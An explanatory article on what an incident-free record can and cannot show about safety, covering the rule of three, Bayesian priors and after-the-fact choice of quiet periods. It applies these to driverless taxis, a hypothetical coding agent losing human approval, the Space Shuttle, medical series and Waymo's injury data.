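# Absence of Observed Incidents as a Reason to Expand What Autonomous Systems May Do

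## How a quiet period is turned into a reason for wider permission

Companies that put driverless cars on public roads, or let AI agents work in their computer systems, seldom give them full permissions at once. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and take actions, such as editing files or making payments, toward a goal someone has set. The cars start in a few neighborhoods, and a person approves the agent's commands at first. If the log contains no crashes or lost data after some months, the operator can argue that nothing has gone wrong, so the cars can drive on the freeway and the agent can work unsupervised.

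*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes a common engineering practice in which a little confidence in a system justifies a little operation, and if that goes well, the operator has grounds for more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, applies the same idea to AI agents. It would let developers relax approval requirements for agents that demonstrate reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

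Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Nobody observed an incident.
2. So no incident occurred.
3. So the incident rate is low.
4. So the rate will be low in the wider scope.
5. So the operator may widen the scope.

In conversation, people usually state only the first and last lines of the argument. Each inference between them depends on a different additional assumption.

### Two invented cases

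Neither of the following cases is real, and the numbers are round for convenience.

A company runs 100 driverless taxis on city streets with speed limits up to 35 miles per hour. Between April and September, each car drives 10,000 miles, for a fleet total of one million. Nobody gets hurt, and the company would now like to add freeways.

Another company has a coding agent that works on the live systems its customers use. The agent has completed 1,000 runs, each a single task such as fixing a bug or altering a database table. An engineer had to approve every command before the agent could execute it. In 960 runs the engineer approved every command as proposed, and in the other 40 the engineer refused or changed at least one. No run destroyed live data. The company now wants to let the agent execute commands without approval.

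### What counts as an incident, and out of how much

An *incident* is an event of a stated kind and severity that the operator wants to avoid. Here, it means a crash that injures someone for the robotaxis, and the deletion or corruption of live data for the agent.

How severe an event must be to count as an incident has to be decided before anyone looks at the log. Suppose a robotaxi fleet had no deaths or injuries over the summer but had 15 minor crashes, such as clipped mirrors and bumps at walking pace. An operator who picks the threshold after reading the log can always set it just above the worst event and report zero incidents. Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, reported Tesla's figure of more than 380,000 such miles with "zero notable incidents", which is hard to interpret without knowing what the company calls notable.

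Zero deaths in a million miles would be almost worthless as evidence of safety. *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) cites a rate of 1.18 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles on American roads in 2016, or about one death per 85 million miles. A fleet with ten times that death rate would still have an almost 90% chance of driving a million miles without killing anyone.

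Counting minor crashes instead gives more events to work with, but Koopman and colleagues point out that anyone who extrapolates from non-fatal crashes to fatal ones must first show that automated cars have the same mix of mishaps as human drivers, which may well not be true. A robotaxi could be very good at avoiding minor crashes and still have a rare but lethal flaw. Bishop and colleagues would ideally count *potential* accidents, including failures that happened to do no harm, but usable data may exist only for the serious accidents that people report. So the definition of what to count is usually a compromise, which is fine as long as it stays the same.

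*Exposure* is the amount of operation in which an incident could have occurred, which is a million miles for the fleet and 1,000 runs for the agent. If 900 of the agent's runs had taken place in a sandbox, an isolated copy from which no command can reach the live systems, only the other 100 would count as exposure to losing live data. A *quiet period* is a stretch of exposure in which nobody observed an incident of the stated kind.

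To calculate a rate from exposure, one divides the exposure into trials, such as miles, trips or runs, chosen partly for convenience. The *rate per trial* is the chance that any one trial contains an incident. Nobody can read this rate directly from the log. Dividing zero incidents by 1,000 runs gives an estimate of zero, which Bishop and colleagues warn is likely to be optimistic.

Statisticians quote an upper bound on the incident rate at a stated *confidence level*, usually 95%. This means that if the true rate were higher than the bound, a record this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time. For 1,000 runs without an incident, the bound is about 3 in 1,000, by a shortcut known as the rule of three. People often take a 95% bound to mean that the rate has a 95% probability of lying below it, but that claim also requires a judgment about the agent's likely incident rate from before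 its first run.

*Scope* covers where and under what conditions a system may act, what tasks, tools and permissions it has, and how far it may act without human approval. For automated vehicles, engineers call this the *operational design domain*. The University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* follows SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary for driving automation, in defining it as the operating conditions for which a vehicle or feature is specifically designed. For the invented fleet, that would include the streets it may use, the 35-mile-per-hour limit and the weather in which the company lets it drive.

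There is no equally settled term for agents, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's *action-space* from its *autonomy*. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on which systems it can reach and whether it can write to them or only read from them. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself. It ranges from a human reviewing and approving every action to the agent working without approval, in which case a human may audit the results afterwards. The coding agent's company plans to leave the action-space unchanged, with the same systems and commands, but to go from approving every action to approving none. The robotaxi company wants to use new roads for cars that already drive themselves.

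### What has to be true at each step

*Nobody observed an incident.* This line describes what a log contains. It is the easiest of the five to establish, but it still requires a fixed definition of an incident, a known amount of exposure, and somebody who was actually looking for incidents.

An empty log supports the conclusion that no incident occurred only if any incident would very likely have been logged. A crash that sets off the airbags meets that condition. But a cyclist who swerves around a stopped robotaxi and breaks a wrist half a block later may never contact the company. An agent that overwrites a column in a table that the accountants open once a year will have a clean record until they open it.

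A quiet period shows that the incident rate is low only if there were enough runs for zero incidents to be meaningful, and the runs were not all near-copies of one easy trial. Someone also has to define "low." Three failures in 1,000 runs would be a good record if the failures were badly formatted code, but most companies would find that rate intolerable if the failures were lost customer data.

The inference that the rate will be low in the wider scope is a prediction, and it holds if future trials resemble past ones in everything that affects whether an incident happens. Bishop and colleagues call this an essential requirement of any statistical learning, and give the example of using summer driving to predict winter driving. The invented fleet has that problem even before it reaches a freeway, because it has driven only from April to September. The freeway then adds merging traffic and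 higher speeds. A car that can't handle a situation can stop in its lane on a quiet street with little danger, but not on a freeway at 65 miles per hour. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they are not prepared for as the company adds cities. The system must also stay the same. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* objects to relying on past data partly because any software update or change of equipment can make them an unreliable guide to the future.

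The coding agent's case looks easier because it will keep doing the same tasks on the same systems. But the agent and the engineer produced the 1,000 clean runs together, and the plan is to remove the engineer. Koopman and colleagues describe the general pitfall: when a human operator keeps a system out of trouble, its record understates the trouble it would get into alone. The engineer stepped in during 40 runs, and may only have disliked some variable names. But if even one of the refused commands would have wiped a table, the agent does not have a clean record on its own.

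Some practitioners would give this agent wider permission. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) includes a rule, taken from one practitioner's article, that a type of action may go ahead without approval once people have approved roughly 95% of such actions unmodified. The invented agent meets that threshold, with 960 of 1,000 runs unmodified, although strictly the rule applies to each type of action separately. The book acknowledges that nobody has measured whether 95% is the right number, and the rule permanently requires human approval for actions that are irreversible or could do wide damage. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a research assistant whose developers set a condition closer to what the inference needs. They want evidence that the assistant can carry out a class of actions reliably without human correction before they let it do so unattended.

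It would not necessarily be better if the engineer had never stepped in. IMDA advises organizations to track how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions, because a very low rate may mean that they are rubber-stamping. In that case, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), the agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings indicate. This would help the company's argument a little, because if the engineer approved everything unread, the agent in effect acted alone for 1,000 runs, which is closer to the evidence the company wants. But an engineer who did not read the commands may not have checked the results either, so an incident might not have reached the log.

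The last line, *So the operator may widen the scope*, is a decision that data alone can't settle. It depends on how much harm an incident would do, who would bear it, whether anyone could undo the damage, and how valuable the wider scope would be. It also depends on how many runs the agent does. Suppose the agent loses live data in 1 of every 1,000 runs on average, a rate that its clean record doesn't rule out. If that rate holds and the agent does 10,000 runs a month once it no longer waits for approvals, the company should expect about ten losses a month.

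Doubts about each step also add up. Someone who is 90% sure of each of the three factual inferences, given the ones before it, is only about 73% sure that the reasoning behind the prediction is sound. Still, a claim can be judged without resolving every doubt. A contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list, in a message titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, recommends checking whether the claim would hold under the best possible conditions, with nothing changed and all the past evidence relevant. If it would not, there is little point in arguing about the other doubts.

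### Why the argument appeals

Much of the appeal is deserved, because safe operation is evidence against a system being very unsafe. If the coding agent (with its engineer) destroyed data in one run out of 100, the chance of 1,000 clean runs in a row would be about 1 in 23,000, so the record all but rules out an agent that bad. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) note that two safety standards, UL 4600 and IEC 61508, explicitly encourage the use of operational evidence. They add that when conditions change, assessors tend to carry over all of the evidence or discard it all. They think both are mistakes, since the evidence is expensive to collect and the old conditions may have a good deal in common with the new.

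Moreover, some evidence comes only from operating the system. A simulator lets a company rehearse rare events, but only those its designers thought to include. Engineers can check older kinds of software against a precise specification, but Bishop and colleagues point out that machine learning undermines those methods. They regard incremental deployment as the only sure way to build up evidence that such a system is safe enough. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests a limited initial deployment for much the same reason, where the likelihood of machine-learning failures is hard to quantify. For agents, IMDA recommends a gradual rollout because testers can hardly anticipate every outcome. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), with its international partners, likewise advises organizations to deploy agents incrementally and keep them to low-risk tasks. An operator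 who refused to learn from operation would have to keep the system at its first, smallest scope forever or widen it without any operating evidence.

Keeping humans in place has drawbacks too. As agents take on longer chains of actions, people cannot approve each one, and those who try get used to clicking yes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites both Anthropic and Perplexity on this approval fatigue. Approving actions without thinking slows the work and protects very little, so there is a real case for saving human attention for the actions that need it.

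The rest of the appeal comes less from evidence than from people relaxing around a machine that has behaved well. IMDA lists automation bias among the risks of agents, and Fintech News Singapore explains the term as over-trusting systems that have performed reliably in the past. New users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users grant it more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Some of that extra freedom surely reflects justified learning about what the tool can do, but users can't easily tell how much. Bishop and colleagues consider intuition notoriously unreliable on this kind of question. They ask, for example, whether 1,000 vehicle-kilometers of safe driving would be enough for 90% confidence that the vehicle will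 cause no accident in the next 100 kilometers, or in the next 1,000.

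## What zero incidents in a given number of trials can show

The hypothetical coding agent finished 1,000 runs without destroying live data, so the 95% upper confidence bound on its incident rate is about 3 in 1,000. The same short calculation works for surgery and space flight.

### Deriving the rule of three

Suppose the agent has an unknown chance p of destroying data on any one run. Its chance of getting through a run safely is 1 − p. If the runs are independent, so that one good run makes the next neither more nor less likely to be good, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. This chance shrinks as p grows, so there is a largest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

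(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n. For 1,000 runs, this approximation gives 3 in 1,000, and the exact answer is 2.99 in 1,000. The approximation is still tolerable for 20 runs, where it gives 15% and the exact answer is 14%.

A similar bound applies to driving, which does not divide naturally into trials. If incidents happen independently at a constant average rate of r per mile, the chance of none in t miles is e^(−rt), the limit of (1 − p)^n as the miles are divided into ever smaller trials. Setting this chance equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound of r = 3.0/t. The invented fleet drove a million miles without injuring anyone, so its bound is 3 injury crashes per million miles. Counting those miles as 200,000 five-mile trips would give 3 per 200,000 trips,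 which is the same rate.

The 3 comes from the choice of 95%. Other confidence levels have other multipliers, and so do records that contain an incident:

| Incidents observed | Confidence level | Multiplier | Bound after 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.3 | 2.3 in 1,000 |
| 0 | 95% | 3.0 | 3.0 in 1,000 |
| 0 | 99% | 4.6 | 4.6 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 95% | 4.74 | 4.7 in 1,000 |

For a record with one incident, the bound is the rate at which zero or one incident would occur only 5% of the time. Solving e^(−x) × (1 + x) = 0.05, where x is the expected number of incidents, gives x = 4.74. Engineers have long used these numbers to qualify components. In the US military standard *MIL-STD-690D*, showing a failure rate of 1% per 1,000 hours with 95% confidence takes 299,375 hours of testing with no failures, or 474,375 hours with one. A single incident therefore raises the bound by a bit more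 than half, a much smaller difference than most people feel between no incidents and one.

### Radiologists and surgeons

A 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", made the rule well known. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, also credit a 1981 note by Louis, and they retell one of the 1983 article's examples. In the example, radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a report on a new agent describes 167 patients with no such reaction.

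Zero reactions in 167 patients does not show that the new agent is safer than the old one. The 95% upper confidence bound on its risk is about 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's known risk. If the two agents were equally risky, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, brought the rule to surgeons, some of whom were then reporting zero deaths or even zero complications from keyhole operations. They collected published series of appendix and gallbladder removals in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the 95% bound ran from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100. They thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to call such an operation the method of choice based on a single series. They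 also warned against treating a small series' high bound as evidence that its surgeons are more dangerous, because the bound is high when a series contains little information.

### Twenty-four Shuttle flights

The Space Shuttle flew 24 times without losing a vehicle before Challenger broke apart in January 1986. Those 24 flights give a 95% upper confidence bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or 11.7%, on the probability of losing a vehicle per flight. The 3/n approximation is slightly rough at n = 24, so this is the exact bound.

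Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among management. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

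The 24 flights without a loss provided little evidence for choosing between these estimates. The chance of such a record is 79% under the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 and 99.98% under management's figure of 1 in 100,000, so it favored management's figure by a factor of less than 1.3. The loss on the 25th flight favored the engineers' figure by a factor of 1,000. To bring the 95% upper bound on the loss rate down to 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

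Every Shuttle flight before the Challenger accident returned safely, but on some of them hot gas eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which were not supposed to erode. Feynman found that officials took the success of those flights as evidence that the erosion was safe. He compared this to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes how often the method works. If many operators each ran a fixed number of trials and applied the rule, at most 5% of them would get a bound below their system's true rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, call this reading rather contrived, since it refers to experiments that nobody carried out.

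The probability that one particular system's rate is below its bound can be far from 95%. Suppose 1,000 companies each have their own coding agent. Ten of the agents are good and destroy data in only 1 of every 100,000 runs on average, and the other 990 are bad and do so in 4 of every 1,000. Each agent does 1,000 runs. About 18 of the bad agents will have no incidents, by luck, as will almost all of the good ones. These 28 or so companies can each report a 95% bound of 3 in 1,000, and for 18 of them it is false. The method still meets its 95% guarantee, because only 18 of the original 1,000 companies got a false bound. But a customer who chooses an agent with a clean record has a nearly two-in-three chance of getting a bad one.

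If most of the agents had been good, the clean records would have been far more trustworthy, even with the same n and bound. Even a 95% probability that the rate is below 3 in 1,000 would not mean the agent is 95% likely to be safe, unless 3 in 1,000 is safe enough.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, avoids part of the problem by asking how far a clean result should shift someone's odds, whatever those odds were. Suppose 520 prompts meant to provoke harmful output all fail to do so. This result multiplies the odds that the model's harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by almost 14, but it multiplies the odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% by only 1.3. A clean record is therefore strong evidence against harms frequent enough that they would probably have appeared in the test, but almost no evidence against much rarer ones.

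### Predicting the next stretch

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible incident rates that reflects how common one believed bad agents to be before seeing the record. It then updates the prior on the evidence. The traditional choice for someone who claims to know nothing is the uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

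Averaged over all those values, the chance of n clean trials in a row is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + m clean trials is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second expression by the first gives the chance that m further trials will be clean, given that n already were:

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

For the coding agent, the chance that the next run goes well is 1,001/1,002, or 99.9%. But the chance that the next 1,000 runs all go well is 1,001/2,001, which is only about one half. If the agent then does 10,000 runs in a month, its chance of finishing the month without destroying data is 9%. (All of this assumes that nothing changes, including the engineer who approves its commands.)

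Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion for software that runs continuously. With no prior knowledge of the failure rate, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a t₀/(t + t₀) chance of running for another t hours without failing. It therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Without other evidence, an observer would have to watch a system run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds of another billion failure-free hours.

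The rule of three limits the average incident rate to 3/n, and the actual count varies around that average, as Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) point out in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*. A limit of "at most 3 in 1,000" therefore doesn't mean that the next 1,000 runs will contain at most three incidents, although this is a common misreading. With a uniform prior and a long incident-free record, the formula gives chances close to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 for zero, one, two and three incidents in the next stretch of equal length. These add up to just under 94%, so reaching 95% requires allowing for a fourth incident. Tuyl and colleagues accordingly suggest a "Rule of Four" for the number of future events.

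A uniform prior cannot lead to the conclusion that a system will never fail. However long the clean record of n trials, the probability that the next m trials will also be clean, (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), falls toward zero as m grows. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2024) describes an alternative, proposed by the biologist in 1932, that gives "never" a positive probability. This can be done by assigning some prior probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, but the results depend heavily on that choice. Someone who began with a 50% probability that the Shuttle could not be lost, and spread the rest uniformly over the possible loss rates, would have been 96% sure after 24 flights that it could not be lost.

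### Is the rule too pessimistic?

Winkler and colleagues think the uniform prior describes people's knowledge poorly. It gives even odds that more than half of all patients will react badly to the new contrast agent, which no radiologist would believe. Other priors that statisticians use to represent ignorance give quite different answers when the count is zero. For the 167 patients, the 95% bound ranges from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on the prior. Specialists have not agreed on which prior to use. Tuyl and colleagues defend the uniform prior against the alternatives, while Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, found no acceptable classical solution and compared several priors for physicists who count rare events.

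Winkler and colleagues recommend using what is already known about the risk. They suppose that the new contrast agent is probably about as risky as the old one, with an average estimate of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, their 95% upper bound is 0.11% instead of 1.8%.

The trouble is how much of that reassurance was there before the first patient. The curve they fitted to those two judgments implies about a 50% chance, before any data, that the risk is below two in a billion. It is hard to imagine a radiologist who would agree to that if asked directly. They did try stronger and weaker priors, and the bound never rose above 0.4%, but all of these priors kept the average at the old agent's risk. With a driverless car or a coding agent, whether the newcomer is as safe as what it replaces is usually the very thing in dispute. (Conservative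 Bayesian inference, which asks for only part of a prior and assumes the worst about the rest, is one attempt at a compromise.)

Their objection to using the bound in decisions is stronger. The newborn daughter of one of the three was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. To work out the chance that she was ill, her doctors needed the test's false-positive rate. The rule of three gives at most 3 in 13,000, which makes the chance of illness about 2%. A best estimate of the false-positive rate makes it about 5%, so using the upper bound was less cautious because it made illness look less likely. Something similar can happen with robotaxis, because people who don't ride in them mostly ride with human drivers, who also crash. A regulator who compares the worst case for robotaxis with the average for human drivers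 could keep people in the more dangerous vehicles.

Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, make a related complaint about incoherent comparisons. In one of their examples, a hospital estimates two serious complications in 500 feeding-tube insertions, a rate of 0.4%. A radiologist then starts checking every tube, and the next 125 insertions cause no serious complications. The rule of three gives 2.4% for the new procedure, which makes it look six times as risky as the old one. They propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate after zero events, which gives 0.32%, and conclude that the change reduced the risk.

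They are right that one should not compare a worst case with a best estimate. The 2.4% should be compared with the old procedure's 95% bound, which is about 1.3%. But their formula is too generous, because its estimate drops below 0.4% after 101 insertions without a complication, whether or not the radiologist helps. Even if the risk had stayed at exactly 0.4%, the hospital would have had a 61% chance of seeing no complications in 125 insertions.

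They also warn, correctly, that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several bounds. The effect can be large. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task, so the unwanted event is the agent succeeding. Suppose the task has four stages, and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. Bounding each stage separately at 97.5% confidence leaves a success chance of up to 31% per stage, and so up to about 0.9% for passing all four in a row. The paper instead treats the 40 failures as a single record, which lowers that bound to about 0.006%. Calculating one bound for the outcome of interest therefore avoids the compounding, but it requires a correct description of the task. By the paper's method, the same 40 failures support a claim that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing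 the task over 169 attempts if every failure sends it back to the start, but over only 10 attempts if it keeps its progress.

A test based on the rule can also reject good systems. Showing with 95% confidence that an incident rate is below 1% takes 299 clean trials in a row. A system with a true rate of 0.5% has about a 22% chance of passing such a test (*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, 2026), so it would fail nearly four times out of five even though its rate is half the limit. An operator can reduce this problem by planning a longer test that allows an incident or two.

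Littlewood and Strigini answered most of these objections in advance. They wrote that quibbles about how to represent ignorance cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude. After 24 Shuttle flights, the 95% bound was 11.7%, and the less conservative formula, 2/(5n), gives 1.7%, but both are more than 1,000 times management's figure of 1 in 100,000. Only a very strong prior could have justified management's figure, and they insist that such a prior needs its own scientific foundation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found its basic message still valid, though they would now put more weight on how confident anyone can be in a claim about reliability.

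### Choosing the window after the fact

These calculations assume that nobody chose the quiet period because it was quiet. Suppose a fleet has one incident a month on average, at random times. The chance that a given month has none is e^(−1), or 37%. Over a year, the chance of at least one quiet calendar month is 99.6%. A company that looks back over the year for a quiet month will therefore almost always find one, so finding one is not evidence of improvement.

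The problem is worse if the company applies the rule of three to its longest quiet stretch. Any stretch of more than three months without an incident gives an upper bound below the true rate of one a month. The chance of at least one such stretch is 44% in a year and 87% in three years, so over three years the company's supposed 95% bound would be too low 87% of the time.

Waiting for an incident-free stretch has the same effect as looking back. If the company resets its counter after every incident and applies for wider permission once the counter reaches three months, it will be able to apply after about 19 months on average, without having become any safer. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that a test needs its own calibration if someone chooses the number of trials or the passing rule after seeing results.

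Bayesian methods allow more freedom in choosing when to stop collecting data. *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (2025) invokes the principle that the rule for ending data collection does not affect the updated probabilities. Under this principle, an operator can stop at a convenient moment if they report everything since the start, but they cannot leave out the earlier months, because the incidents in them are part of the data.

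An operator can also choose which kind of incident to report after seeing the results. Suppose a company tracks 20 kinds, each of which happens three times a year on average. Each kind has a 5% chance of not occurring in a given year, so if the kinds are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will not occur, and the company can report that one. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes that the rule of three was built for a single kind of event and develops intervals that hold for several at once. A simple correction for 20 kinds is to use 6/n instead of 3/n.

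Feynman found NASA redefining failure in a similar way. The Federal Aviation Administration counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. After cracks appeared in the Shuttle's engines, some argued that only a completely broken blade should count, and by that definition no engine had failed.

The simplest protection is to fix the starting date and the definition of an incident in advance, then count everything. Testers who want to be free to stop at any time can use a bound that stays valid whenever they do. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes such a bound on the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. The paper tests it in 1,000 simulated evaluations on a collection of 4,961 AI coding sessions, where the true chance is known.

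## How much operation is needed to bound rare harm

By the rule of three, an operator who wants to show that an incident rate is below p needs about 3/p trials without an incident, or 3 million for a target of 1 in a million. For the worst harms, this is often more trials than any operator could collect before asking for wider permission.

### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from RAND, an American policy institute. Their benchmark was the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than that. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet at the time had 55 cars and had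 driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

The required mileage depends on the human death rate, which was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) puts the American average at around one death per 80 million miles, or 1.25 per 100 million. That lowers the requirement from RAND's 275 million miles to 240 million, because a worse human record is easier to match. The confidence level matters more. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for vehicle components, and at that level RAND's figure would fall to 64 million miles.

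Kalra and Paddock repeated the exercise for more common events and for more ambitious claims:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is at most the human rate, after no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
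| The rate is 20% better than the human rate (80% chance of passing) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The claim in the first row requires the least driving to support, but cars that were 20% safer than human drivers would have only a 9% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Showing an improvement of that size requires comparing the number of deaths with the number human drivers would have caused.

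Kalra and Paddock found that it takes about 5 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that cars with a 20% lower death rate are safer than human drivers. Over that distance, average human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer cars about 43. A count of 43 typically varies by its square root, between 6 and 7, by chance. For 95% confidence, the gap has to be 1.645 times that variation, or about 11 deaths, which is the difference between 54 and 43. But the safer cars' actual count is about as likely to be above 43 as below it, so they would pass the test only half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes the 11 billion miles in the table, or 215 billion if the cars are only 5% safer.

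Large improvements are much easier to demonstrate. If the cars had one-fifth of the human death rate, they would pass a test of 578 million miles that allowed up to two deaths 87% of the time. That distance is long but no longer impractical. Google's project has since become the robotaxi company Waymo, and Waymo (2026) counted more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 and 271 million three months later. At about 50 million miles a quarter, the 5 billion miles would take 25 years, compared with 225 years for RAND's imaginary fleet of 100 cars.

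### Hours without a failure

Engineers encountered the same arithmetic long before driverless cars. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions such as an emergency shutdown into four safety integrity levels. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) lists how many failure-free hours each level would require of a function that runs continuously. The last row of the table below applies the same rule to the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

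| Requirement | Allowed failures per hour | Clean hours for 95% confidence | Clean hours for 99% confidence | Years for one unit running nonstop (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 |
| Level 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 340 |
| Level 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 |
| Level 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 34,000 |
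| Aviation target | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 340,000 |

Running many units at once shortens the wait, which is often sufficient for the lower levels. A thousand identical controllers could collect the hours for level 2 in about four months. But 1,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day would still need more than 800 years to collect the hours for the aviation target.

Enough failure-free hours are not sufficient evidence on their own either. Ladkin describes a common case in which a customer wants to run a level 3 function on an existing operating system and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours, over three times the requirement. The calculation assumes that the chance of failing in the next instant is the same however long the system has been running. But an operating system keeps the effects of earlier operation in its memory, so Ladkin argues that an independent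 trial would have to be a whole run from startup to shutdown. Each run involves a practically unique sequence of inputs, and the customer would have to show that future use will follow the same pattern. He concludes that supporting the claim this way is nearly infeasible, although an annex to the standard recommends the approach specifically for operating systems.

### Waymo's record on injuries

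Waymo's record is the best available example of what a large amount of driving can establish. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. The count includes every crash in which anyone was hurt, inside or outside the car, regardless of fault.

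Waymo's percentages imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, so this is not an argument from zero incidents. A count of 183 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 157 to 212, which means a reduction of between 79% and 85% if the human rate is treated as exactly known. Chance cannot plausibly explain a difference that large.

An unfair comparison might explain the reduction, so most of the serious criticism concerns the human benchmark. Waymo builds the benchmark from police-reported crashes in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for injury crashes that are not reported to the police, which are 32% of the total by a federal estimate. If that correction is too large, it exaggerates Waymo's advantage, but the reduction would still be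 about 74% without it.

Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he had not seen an unbiased and transparent analysis. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quoted a defender of Waymo who agreed that outside analysis would be more credible, but pointed out that the data were public and nobody else had done it.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group that insurers fund. For *Rise of the machines*, they read the crash descriptions that companies must file with the federal government and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Its crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate (95% interval 0.25 to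 0.40). For crashes with nonfatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

The second interval is wide because only 14 Waymo crashes fell into that category. Another seven had injuries of unknown severity. Adding the unknown cases to both sides gives a ratio of about 0.25, so the result doesn't depend on how one classifies them. The researchers acknowledge that judgments about what a reasonable person would report are subjective, but they reached nearly the same answer as Waymo using a different method.

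Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, raised another objection with Zipper. Robotaxis drive around half their miles empty, so they have fewer people inside to hurt. Teoh and colleagues found this effect in their data, where 81% of the crashes involving an empty Waymo caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those involving an occupied one. But empty cars cannot account for most of the difference, because Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also down by 82%.

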